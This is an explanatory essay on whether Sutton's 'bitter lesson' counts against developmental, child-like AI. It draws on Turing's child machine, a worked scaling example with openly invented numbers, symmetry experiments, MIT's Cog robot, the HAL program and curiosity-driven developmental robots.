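# The bitter lesson as an argument against developmental and child-like AI design

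## Sutton's argument and the designs it is used against

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation have in the long run beaten designs that build in human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment), made it in a blog post, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It has since become a common objection to the much older idea that the way to get an adult mind in a machine is to build a child's mind and raise it.

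Developmental AI designs copy some feature of how children grow, such as what infants know at the start, how their senses mature, or how their parents teach them. The objection is that these features are human knowledge about minds, that building in such knowledge loses in the long run, and that giving machines an infancy or a schooling is therefore wasted effort. A popular guide on the website CodeSOTA lists things not to build in, including object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) and theory of mind (knowing that other people have beliefs and wishes). Sutton's essay mentions neither by name, and whether the objection's conclusion follows depends on exactly what he argued.

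Sutton writes about compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Developmental researchers mostly promise sample efficiency, which is how well a learner does for a given amount of data. *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that infants learn flexible and transferable representations from relatively few and relatively mixed examples. A design can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

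### What Sutton argued

Sutton begins with the cost per unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project lasts only a few years, and researchers plan it as if their computing power will stay fixed. If it did, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system. But over slightly more time than one project takes, far more computation becomes available, and researchers whose methods can use it pull ahead.

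He then makes four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which is to scale up search (trying out huge numbers of possibilities) and learning.

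Sutton takes his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture what human players understand. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or "generalized cylinders", but have since replaced them with neural networks that learn their own features.

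Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why, in practice, built-in knowledge can hurt rather than merely stop helping. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, people grow attached to their own approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation. Only the third reason is technical, and a disciplined laboratory could presumably avoid the first two, which concern how researchers behave.

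Sutton bases his advice on the view that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. He argues that designers should therefore stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find good approximations to this complexity, and the search for these approximations "should be by our methods, not by us".

The history of computer chess supports Sutton's argument less neatly than his essay suggests. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in some rough notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined roughly 200 million positions a second but also scored them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file with a pawn in the way if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's makers thought this feature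 was critical in the second game of the match. So the first famous victory of computation also relied on human knowledge. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself to play from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. That would be consistent with Sutton's argument, but it would make the argument depend heavily on the phrase "in the long run".

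### Turing's child machine and the six ingredients

Alan Turing arrived at the idea of a child-like machine by estimating how much work it would take to program a machine by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) supposed that a machine would need at most about 10^9 binary digits of storage to pass for a human in written conversation with a judge. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded, and he thought a faster method was desirable.

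Turing traced the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He suggested writing a program for the child's mind and then educating it. He presumed that the child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process would resemble evolution, with human judgement in place of natural selection.

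Turing was closer to Sutton than one might expect. He proposed building a child's mind because coding an adult's by hand was too slow, and because he hoped a child's would need little coding. He also proposed that the machine should become more likely to repeat actions shortly followed by a reward and less likely to repeat those shortly followed by a punishment, which resembles the reinforcement learning on which Sutton built his career. But Turing left open whether the child should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference "built in", and he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. The pupil would also need a language in which to take instruction, because a teacher who used only rewards and punishments could convey no more information than the number of them given.

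Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe systems with bodies that start from innate competences, develop others on their own and acquire the rest from people. They admit that such systems have not yet surpassed children younger than toddlers. *The Next Big Thing(s)* adds curiosity and change over time to the factors that shape what infants learn. The most recent work concerns values. *Formal Raising* (2026) traces "model raising", Aydin and colleagues' proposal to shape a model's values as it develops, back to Turing's child machine. It treats intelligence as the outcome of a structured developmental process but does not ask engineers to imitate children literally.

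Six ingredients cover most of what people have tried.

| Ingredient | What the designer does | What goes into the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Gives the learner notions of objects, agents, number or space before training | Human content |
| Maturational limits | Begins with a small memory, blurred vision or stiff joints, and relaxes the limit over time | A schedule, with no facts about the world |
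| Ordered input | Arranges examples or tasks, usually from easy to hard | Human judgements of difficulty, unless the learner picks its own order |
| Bodily exploration | Lets the learner act and learn from the results, often with a reward for novelty | A learning method |
| Caregiver teaching | Has a person show, name, correct and praise | Human content, by way of the data |
| Upbringing of values | Trains the learner on what to care about, early or in stages | Human content, by way of the data and the goal |

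Sutton argues directly against building in starting knowledge. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025), which contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up", compares his list of what not to build in with what psychologists call core knowledge, the early and possibly innate understanding of objects, actions, number, space and social relations. The two overlap heavily, since both include space, objects and other agents. Luo, Li and Deng also object to the form of the argument. They consider it a priori to claim that scale will remove every remaining gap because it worked before, without knowing how it worked.

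Sutton cannot be asking for a learner with nothing built in. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others before it has seen the data. Wilson and Frank, in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, state this as a condition of systematic generalisation, citing an argument from 1980. Sutton cares where the bias comes from, and he wants search to find it. His argument therefore allows for some innate knowledge. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a system in which simulated evolution shapes the starting network and the network then learns within its lifetime, so that "one level's innateness is another level's learning". The paper follows a suggestion by the researcher Jeff Clune, who extended Sutton's point from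 the knowledge in a system to the learning algorithm itself. By this reasoning, Sutton could accept an infant endowment that an automated search discovered, but not one that a psychologist wrote down.

Sutton's argument does not count against bodily exploration. He wants agents "that can discover like we can", and a robot that pokes at things to find out what happens does this. It is harder to say whether the argument applies to maturational limits and ordered input. These designs include no claims about objects or people, but they do rely on a theory of how learning works, and Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think". That theory may be very general, though. Luo and colleagues note that Piaget, the psychologist who described childhood as a series of stages, explained growth by two processes that are not specific to any subject: fitting new experience into existing mental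 structures, and rebuilding those structures when it does not fit.

Teaching and upbringing provide plenty of human content, but as experience to learn from. Sutton barely discusses this in his essay. Values raise a further difficulty, because all four of his fields have an undisputed score. A program wins or loses the game, and it transcribes a word correctly or incorrectly. More compute raises the score but doesn't determine what it should measure.

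### A worked example

Whether a child-like ingredient is worth having depends on how its advantage changes with scale. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what to look for.

Let C be the compute used for training, measured in multiples of the compute used in a small first experiment. Suppose a general learner has error C^(−0.3), so its error roughly halves with every tenfold increase in compute. A second learner has a child-like ingredient and an error of 0.10 + 0.20·C^(−0.3). The smaller coefficient, 0.20, gives it a head start. The 0.10 is error that no amount of compute removes, because something the designer built in is slightly wrong.

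| Compute C | General learner | Designed learner, with floor | Designed learner, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.103 | 0.003 |

At C = 1 the designed learner leads, with 0.30 against the general learner's 1.00, a result worth publishing. The curves meet where C^(−0.3) = 0.10 + 0.20·C^(−0.3). This gives 0.80·C^(−0.3) = 0.10, so C^(−0.3) = 1/8 and C = 8^(10/3) = 1,024. Beyond that point the general learner wins by a growing margin. This matches the history Sutton describes, in which designed systems make a real early gain, then plateau and lose to general methods.

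If the designed learner's error has no floor, it is 0.20·C^(−0.3), a fifth of the general learner's at every compute budget, and the general learner never catches up. To match it, the general learner needs k times as much compute, where k^(−0.3) = 0.20, so k is about 214. The ingredient still counts as human knowledge and still helps at first, but the argument against the design fails without the floor.

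So the case against child-like AI depends on Sutton's third observation. A floor on error is only the most extreme form of it, because a design that improves more slowly than its rival also falls behind eventually. For example, a design with an error of 0.20·C^(−0.2) has no floor, but the general learner still overtakes it at C = 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

Nielsen complains that "ultimately", Sutton's word for when general methods win, could mean five years or a hundred. Current growth rates give a rough answer for these invented curves. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 1,024 takes about 4.3 years and a factor of 9.8 million takes ten. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so a laboratory that kept its budget flat and waited for better chips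 would need about 17 years to gain the factor of 1,024. The lead without a floor equals 3.3 years of frontier growth and stays the same as long as both sides grow.

Experiments rarely produce such clean curves, and their results are easy to misread. A comparison at a single size cannot distinguish a lasting gain from a temporary one, since both designed learners look excellent at C = 1. A narrowing gap in error also does not prove that a gain is fading. Without the floor, the difference in error shrinks from 0.80 at C = 1 to 0.05 at C = 10,000, while the advantage in compute stays at 214 times. A lasting gain remains after a large increase in data and compute, so finding one requires measurements at several scales.

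Real plateaus exist, including one in vision, which is one of Sutton's own examples. The networks he praised in 2019 were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters all over a picture. The designer has therefore built in the idea that a cat is a cat wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and has far less of this built-in structure. When both kinds of network were pretrained (given their first and largest round of training) on smaller image collections, the convolutional ones did better. But they plateaued sooner, and the Vision Transformer overtook them on a collection of some 300 million images.

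That looks like the table above, including the crossing. But *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, reports that later researchers trained convolutional networks with modern procedures and reached similar accuracy. At least part of the plateau therefore came from the training procedure rather than the built-in idea. Old developmental projects that stalled may also have been held back by their training methods, since nobody has rerun most of them with current ones.

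### Brooks: the human work goes somewhere else

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun building a humanoid robot called Cog in 1992, replied six days after Sutton's post with *A Better Lesson*. He argues that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolution, which builds in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in an image, and he thought that making a network learn this instead would require many orders of magnitude more training. People also choose the architecture for each problem, design chips around particular networks, and collect and label the training sets, which Brooks considers as much a way of building in knowledge as writing it down. He adds that humans often need only a handful of examples where machines need a vast number, that Moore's law is slowing, and that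 a self-driving car's computers use 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. He concludes that we should count the total cost of a solution.

Some of Brooks's objections have aged badly. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* found that Vision Transformers generally beat convolutional networks with the same computational budget, so learning what convolution had built in did not take orders of magnitude more compute, at least at large scale. Moore's law in the narrow sense may have slowed, but Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and higher spending has further increased the compute available. Brooks was right about the expense, though, as Epoch AI also finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

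The claim about architecture is sound but weakens Sutton's argument less than Brooks supposed, because Sutton said that people should build methods and let those methods find the contents. The line between method and content is vague, however. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, give an example from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Most schemes for telling the model where each word stands are fixed, not learned, and they include a human assumption that nearby words matter more than distant ones. That assumption could be considered part of the method or a piece of knowledge about language. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks concedes that throwing out explicit phonemes and edge-finding was critical to success in speech and vision. But he notes that speech systems typically still receive sound that engineers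 have filtered, cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of making telephone speech intelligible to human ears.

The point about data matters most for child-like design. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anybody needs. The post argues that language models fit even the soft reading badly. A Go program can generate its own games, but people had to write the text that language models learn from, so scaling up increased the dependence on human knowledge. Sutton has since said that it is an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson.

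Most people who cite the bitter lesson count language models as a success for general methods. On that view, human knowledge is admissible when it arrives as data, as a caregiver's lessons and a moral upbringing do, so they cannot dismiss such teaching just because a human supplied it. They can still object that teaching supplies too little data, since the web holds trillions of words and a patient teacher produces a few thousand an hour. That objection is serious, but it concerns how far teaching can scale, which experiments can settle.

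### Where built-in symmetry pays

Nielsen's notes contain a more direct challenge, because it concerns symmetries, which are on Sutton's own list of things to leave out. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told Nielsen that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating the behaviour of particles on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the designer enforces the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

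In 2019 a follower of Sutton could answer that these were early gains that would disappear with more compute. Two groups have since tested this. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of network to predict how solid objects move and collide in simulation. One was a standard transformer. The other had the symmetries of space built in, so that when the scene is rotated, its prediction rotates too, a property called equivariance. The equivariant network had the lower error at every compute budget tested, from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs, by a similar factor each time. This is the case in the right-hand column of the table, where the built-in design leads and its error shows no sign of levelling off. The equivariant network also did better with scarce data, but the standard one could close that gap if it trained long enough on rotated and shifted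 copies of its examples.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger result in chemistry, where the advantage of building symmetry into a network grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, and fitted the results with the same formula as the worked example, a floor plus a power of compute. They had no theoretical value for the floor, so they assumed in this formula that it was about zero. A separate fit, to model size and dataset size, did give a floor of about zero for every kind of network. The advantage grew because the exponents improved with the amount of symmetry in the architecture. Merely penalising the network for breaking the symmetry did not bring the same benefit.

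These experiments are good but limited. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical FLOPs, and two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, because current chips and software suit the standard transformer better. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured hours on the chip and still found different exponents, but their largest models had to fit on a single graphics processor. Neither study comes near the scale of a frontier language model. There is also evidence on the other side. Brehmer and colleagues themselves mention prominent systems for protein folding and molecular shapes whose makers dropped built-in symmetry and trained on transformed copies of the data. In particle physics, Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues compared a symmetric network with one that had learned the structure of the data through large-scale pretraining, and the two performed about equally on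 three hard tasks.

Still, the claim that building in knowledge "always plateaus" is false as a general law. Built-in knowledge can keep its value over at least a thousandfold range of compute. For symmetry, one of the four things Sutton named, the burden of proof is now on those who expect that value to fade.

It is less clear how far this helps a designer of child-like machines, because an infant's knowledge of objects is less exact than the symmetry of space, which a mathematician can write down in one line. The rule that things go on existing when hidden holds for a ball behind a screen, less well for an ice cube and not at all for a soap bubble. Each exception the designer leaves out adds a little to the floor. Knowledge of other people's intentions is vaguer still. If Rezende's suggestion is right, an infant's sense of space should be the safest thing to build in, and its sense of other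 minds the riskiest.

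## Two machines meant to grow up: Cog and HAL

From 1993 to 2003, long before Brooks answered Sutton, his group worked on Cog, a robot that was supposed to acquire human abilities in roughly the order a baby does. It had a torso, two arms and a head with cameras for eyes. HAL, a program from an Israeli company called Ai, was supposed to learn conversation from a human caretaker. Neither machine developed adult abilities, but this supports Sutton's argument only if the child-like design itself limited them. Machines can fail for many other reasons.

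### The plan of 1993

In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) argued that a humanoid robot like Cog was worth attempting because, for the first time, there was plausibly enough computation to run one. They wanted to build a general-purpose robot and to better understand human thought. They also drew on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who held that people understand abstract things through bodily experience, as when we think of a career as a journey along a path. If that is right, a machine without a body would lack the experience that abstract thought is built on.

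The memo ends with a chart of the plan to get from a newborn's eye movements to something like consciousness in four years, from September 1993 to September 1997. The chart also includes locating sounds, grasping, face recognition, taking turns in speech, "proto language" and imagination. Another item, "multiple-drafts emergence", refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness.

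Brooks and Stein expected to make only limited progress, and thought the main benefit would come from the attempt rather than the robot. They also warned that students would work on separate projects and that some of the pieces would be incompatible. Brooks was bolder with reporters. He told MIT News (1994) that he would know the project had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot". In Jackson's *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*, he says, "We're building a human being."

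In their memo, Brooks and Stein were enthusiastic about compute, but for a different reason from Sutton's. They needed many processors so that the robot could keep up with a stream of sights and sounds. Their planned software, carried over from their insect-like robots, consisted of many small programs exchanging simple messages over fixed connections. To improve such a robot, a programmer added another layer of behaviour. They considered neural networks but decided that the gap between neuroscience and a complete working system was still too large. Extra processors would therefore let Cog run more behaviours at once, but programmers would still have to design most of them.

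### Four principles

Five years later, in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998) organised the work around development, social interaction, embodiment and integration. They believed human intelligence results from all four, and that copying them would make an engineer's job easier.

The Cog group used "development" to mean that each skill should build on earlier ones, and that tasks should get harder only as the learner improves. Babies start with blurred vision and coarse control of their limbs, which gives them less to cope with. In social interaction, a caregiver removes distractions, points out what matters and helps the child do things it could not yet do alone. The group built a second robot, an expressive head called Kismet, for this kind of interaction. If a person demonstrated something too quickly, such a robot could look confused, and the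 person would naturally slow down.

Embodiment means relying on the body's physical interaction with the world for some of the control. A simple oscillator drove each joint of Cog's arms and adjusted its rhythm to what it sensed at that joint. The oscillators were not connected to one another, but when Cog held a slinky between its hands, the pull of the toy brought the two arms into step. Without it, the arms moved independently. Integration means using the senses together. Things that make noise often move, so Cog could use its cameras to find the source of a sound and then use that location to train its hearing.

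Most of these principles describe ways of learning, so Sutton's argument is a weak objection to them. But a programmer has to turn the principles into a working robot, and may build in a great deal of human knowledge along the way. Brooks and colleagues listed open questions about what would allow such a system to scale and how subsystems with conflicting goals could act coherently.

### Learning to reach

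The group's best example of development was reaching for something Cog could see. A point in a camera image has two coordinates, but turning towards the object and reaching for it involved nine degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. In *Humanoid Robots*, Adams, Breazeal and colleagues describe how the group split this into two easier problems, following the order in which infants learn hand-eye coordination.

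Cog first learned, by trial and error, which eye movement would bring a given point in the image to the centre of its view. Its head and neck then turned to face the target, so the direction of its gaze recorded where the target was.

Next, Cog learned a second mapping, from gaze direction to arm movement. It built each reach by blending a small set of fixed postures, an idea taken from experiments on the spinal cords of frogs and rats. After each attempt, Cog located its arm with its cameras and used the mapping it had already learned for eye movements to convert the arm's position into a gaze direction. The difference between this direction and the target's was the error, which Cog used to correct the second mapping. After a few hours of unsupervised practice, the robot could reach effectively.

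Learning in stages had a real benefit here, because Cog's first skill, moving its eyes, supplied the error signal for its second, reaching, and nobody had to label each reach as good or bad. The eye-movement software was also general enough to work on different hardware. *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*, from MIT News, reports that when the group gave Cog a new head with completely different mechanics, they ran the same program again and the robot relearned the movements.

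Adams and colleagues call the two-step method computationally simpler, but they report no trial in which a robot tried to learn everything at once, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also found that Cog could only blend its starting postures, so it had no way to represent a position outside the region they covered. More practice would not have helped. This limit resembles the floor in the worked example, but the assumption at fault was the theory of postures, which a designer could replace while keeping the stages.

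Cog's makers hoped that each skill would make the next one easier. Reaching did become easier once Cog could look. But Brian Scassellati, a graduate student on the project, told MIT News that it was not clear what other tasks reaching would make easier.

### How much Cog learned and how much people designed

Cog had critics from the start. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the group should have written a simulation instead, because he thought robotics was really a software problem. Brooks and colleagues answered that a real robot takes less computation than a simulated one, since gravity, friction and human visitors don't have to be simulated. That was a fair point in the 1990s, but physical robots break and cannot practise faster than real time.

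Joanna Bryson, who worked on Cog as a student, raised a problem closer to the idea of a robot infancy. Bryson, in *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, a design paper from the project's early years, divides behaviour into three kinds according to where it comes from:

- Provided learning is whatever the agent has without doing anything itself, such as an animal's body and reflexes or a robot's hardware and fixed programs.
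- Required learning fills in particular values that the design leaves open. A barn owl, for instance, has to learn to locate sounds with a head of its own particular shape.
- Open learning adds new skills by general methods and continues throughout life.

Bryson cites a hypothesis from animal research that animals evolve to learn individually only when nothing else can determine what they should do. In one experiment, rats poisoned by their water learned to avoid its taste but not the lights and noises that came with it, while rats shocked when they drank learned the reverse. Even learning by association seems to come with built-in expectations about what causes what.

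Bryson recommended the same rule of thumb for Cog: build in as much as possible, including what the robot should find rewarding, and have it learn the rest. This was because a baby takes about two years to start combining words, and a team that gave Cog that long would discover its mistakes far too late. Bryson also saw that hard-wiring how Cog handled objects might remove the experience on which language depends.

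Looking and reaching were both required learning by Bryson's definitions. People decided what Cog would learn, from which signals and in what order, and the robot learned the numerical values. This was more than an ordinary factory robot did, but far less than a child does, because children also learn things nobody planned.

The social side of the project advanced even more slowly. In *Imitation and Mechanisms of Joint Attention*, Scassellati (1999) planned four stages: making eye contact, following another person's gaze, pointing to ask for something, and pointing to share interest in it. Infants make eye contact by three months and point to share interest at about twelve months. Six years into the project, Cog could find faces and eyes and copy a nod, but the group was still working on the first stage.

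### Where Cog ended

Marjanović, a student who spent ten years working on Cog, gives a frank account of the outcome in *Teaching an Old Robot New Tricks* (2003). He had hoped to teach the robot to make pancakes from a packet mix. He writes that he would "venture to say that none of the grandest goals" of the project were achieved, and that Cog still could not learn a real task that people find simple.

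| On the 1993 chart | What the group achieved |
|---|---|
| Eye movements, and coordination of eyes and head | Working by 1998, with some of the skills learned |
| Reaching and grasping | Reaching within a limited region, and a hand that learned to grasp by sensing stiffness |
| Recognising faces and gestures | Finding faces and eyes, copying nods and simple gestures, telling animate from inanimate objects |
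| Taking turns in speech, and proto-language | Kismet's vocal and facial responses, assembled from hard-coded parts |
| Symbols and imagination | Not achieved |

Cog could also turn a crank, saw wood and drum along with a human drummer. Its arms were well engineered, with springs between the motors and joints that made them safe to stand beside. But these abilities came from separate projects, and Cog never had them all at once. According to Marjanović, almost none of the earlier work involved lasting learning of new behaviour. The imitation program discarded each gesture as soon as it detected another, and Kismet learned nothing about the people whose attention it held.

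Marjanović wanted to fix this with a system that would find out for itself which relationships were worth learning, because he believed an intelligent machine has to partly build itself. Sutton would argue something close to this sixteen years later. A trainer could move Cog's arm to a position, squeeze its hand as a reward, and repeat this until the robot began to adopt the position unprompted. The trainer could then teach it to make that movement when it saw a red ball. Marjanović reshaped one of the movements over ten minutes by tugging the arm a little higher each time, without having to teach its cue again.

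This was open learning of a very simple kind. Each part of the system could learn only one thing at a time, and it processed its experience in batches of about five minutes. If a trainer started halfway through a batch, the system might discard the lesson.

The new system could not even relearn the reaching skill of the 1990s on its own. Cog's random arm movements mostly went out to the side, so it rarely saw its own hand, and when it did, its vision was too imprecise. Marjanović had to hold the head still, move the arm by hand and have a person label 50,000 samples.

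Marjanović used them to compare two ways of predicting where the hand would appear in the image. One had the geometry of a jointed arm partly built in, and the other averaged similar past examples. With clean data they were about equally good, with typical errors of 20 and 21 pixels. When he replaced 80% of the training data with junk, the correlation between prediction and reality fell from 0.82 to 0.64 for the method with built-in geometry, and from 0.79 to 0.19 for the other. In this test, built-in knowledge helped mainly when the data was bad. Marjanović tested only one size of dataset, so the results don't show whether a much larger one would have closed the gap.

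Cog's designers did not always know what their robot depended on. It seemed to look around the room naturally until, one night, the program that picked out bright colours froze and Cog began to stare at the ceiling. Its program for detecting skin tones had been drawing its gaze upwards, and only the colour program's response to the blue floor had balanced this. In a room with a different floor, Cog would have stared at the ceiling all the time.

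Development of Cog had ceased by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

### HAL

Unlike Cog's builders, the company Ai thought a machine could develop humanlike intelligence without a body. Around 2000 and 2001 it was developing HAL, a text-only learner that exchanged typed messages with a caretaker and received rewards for good replies. Ai claimed that HAL conversed like a toddler and would in time reach an adult level, but HAL never did.

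Even if accepted, the claim about toddlers is weak evidence of progress. Toddlers say little and often change the subject, so a program can resemble one without being able to develop further. Testing the forecast would have required measurements at several ages. Teaching HAL was also slow. A caretaker typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce only about seven million words a year. This outline is too bare to establish whether the method, the amount of text or the company's money was the first to fall short.

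### What stopped Cog

More is known about Cog, and the best-supported explanation is that its hand-built parts did not combine. Marjanović says he would have liked to include the earlier projects in his new system, but the robot was "quickly sliding into obsolescence". He thought adapting any one of them would probably require another dissertation by another student. Brooks and Stein had expected some incompatibility, and hardware changes made it worse. Cog had already had a new head and three generations of arms by the age of four, and by 2003 it was on its third computing system.

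People built parts by hand partly because they were short of compute, which makes the two hard to separate. Scassellati notes that the leading methods for detecting faces were too slow to run in real time, so he used a fixed template of the relative brightness of the parts of a face and searched only where something had moved.

Cog had little computation to learn with. In 2003 it had 28 processors running at 200 to 800 MHz. If all of them had run nonstop for a year at the top speed, doing one operation per cycle, they would have done roughly 7 × 10^17 operations. That is less than the largest single training run in Brehmer and colleagues' symmetry experiments. About half of the processors were also busy with Cog's sensors and motors. Brooks and Stein may have been right that there was enough computation to run a humanoid, but there was far too little for it to develop through learning.

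Experience was just as scarce. The reaching skill took a few hours of practice and Marjanović's lessons took minutes, while a baby gets thousands of waking hours a year.

The evidence doesn't show whether the project's funding ended or the group simply moved on. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the project in the late 1990s. Marjanović complains of ageing hardware and misses colleagues who had graduated, but both complaints could fit either explanation.

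The remaining possibility, and the most important for the bitter lesson, is that the developmental idea itself plateaued. The limit on Cog's reaching was a plateau in only one component, and it came from a theory about frogs and rats. Testing the whole idea would have meant giving the same staged design ten or a hundred times the experience and seeing whether it kept improving. Nobody could run that test on Cog because it changed too often and practised too little.

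## Robots that learn in stages and robots trained on large datasets

After 2000, several groups tried to build robots that would depend less on their programmers than Cog had. Juyang Weng's group at Michigan State University wanted a robot whose program did not specify any task. At Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan let a robot choose what to practise. A European consortium built the iCub, a child-sized humanoid, for laboratories around the world. This field of research became known as developmental robotics.

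The robots that now attract most of the money come from companies that train one large network on thousands of hours of recorded robot work. These robots can do far more than any developmental robot could. But the developmental robots practised for only hours or days, so the comparison doesn't show how well their methods would have worked with more practice.

### A robot with no task in its program

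Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, wrote their aim as a pair of equations. In ordinary robotics, a human designer H uses a task T and the robot's working conditions E to produce an agent, A = H(E, T). In what they called autonomous mental development, the designer uses only E and produces a newborn agent, A(0) = H(E). Once the robot is on, nobody may edit its internal representations. Teachers can influence it only through its sensors and moving parts, as parents do with a child.

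Weng and Zhang argued that a robot's learning rules could be as general as the brain's. They based this partly on experiments in which neuroscientists rerouted visual signals to the hearing areas of young animals' brains, and the tissue there came to represent what the animals saw. Sutton could have agreed with most of this, since Weng and Zhang wanted to write a learning method and let the robot get its knowledge from experience, and they thought task-specific representations made robots brittle.

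Their main robot, SAIL, was a human-sized machine on wheels with one arm and two cameras. It ran on a PC with 512 MB of memory. To teach it to follow a corridor, a person walked it through the university's engineering building, pushing it in the right direction. As it moved, the robot learned which features of the camera image went with which movement. After four trips, the teacher began letting go and corrected it only when necessary. After about ten trips, SAIL could find its way by vision alone.

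SAIL also learned 15 spoken commands. A trainer said a command and then touched the sensor that produced the right movement. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, the robot obeyed about 90% of the time. The trainer tested each arm, hand and eye command only ten times, and the robot obeyed "hand close" in eight of its ten tests.

Once SAIL knew some commands, the trainer could steer it by voice instead of pushing it. Weng and Zhang say this made training more efficient and precise. Cog's makers had hoped for this kind of benefit. But Weng and Zhang give no figure for the improvement and do not report whether SAIL would have learned much more from a hundred trips or a thousand commands.

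### Curiosity as an algorithm

SAIL needed a teacher for nearly everything. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, objected to having people plan a robot's lessons. A robot that learns throughout its life might need thousands of tasks, each with its own series of easier versions. People are also bad at judging which tasks will be easy for a robot. They wanted the robot to work out for itself the order in which to learn things.

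An obvious approach is to reward the robot for surprise, so that it does whatever it predicts worst. The trouble is that some things stay unpredictable however long one studies them. Such a robot might drive into a wall again and again, because it could never predict exactly how it would bounce. Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded learning progress instead, meaning the rate at which prediction errors fall. Their algorithm works as follows:

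1. The robot stores every experience as a record of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. It sorts these experiences into regions of similar situations and actions. When a region holds too many (about 250), the robot splits it in two.
3. Each region has its own predictor, which guesses the result of an action. The robot records how wrong each guess was.
4. For each region, the robot averages roughly the last 25 errors and subtracts this from the same average 15 experiences earlier. The difference is the learning progress.
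5. The robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and picks the action with the most progress. Part of the time it acts at random, so that it keeps gathering data elsewhere.

For example, suppose the robot's average error has stayed at 0.50 for hitting the wall, fallen from 0.05 to 0.04 for looking around, and fallen from 0.40 to 0.30 for pushing a toy. Progress is the drop in error, which is 0, 0.01 and 0.10 respectively, so the robot pushes the toy. When it has learned all it can about the toy, progress there drops to zero and it switches to another activity.

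The first test used a simulated robot on wheels that could make sounds at a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random, which the robot could not learn to predict. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to learn. Sounds in a third range made the toy stand still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot began by acting at random, then turned to the second range and later to the third. It largely ignored the first range, where there was nothing to learn.

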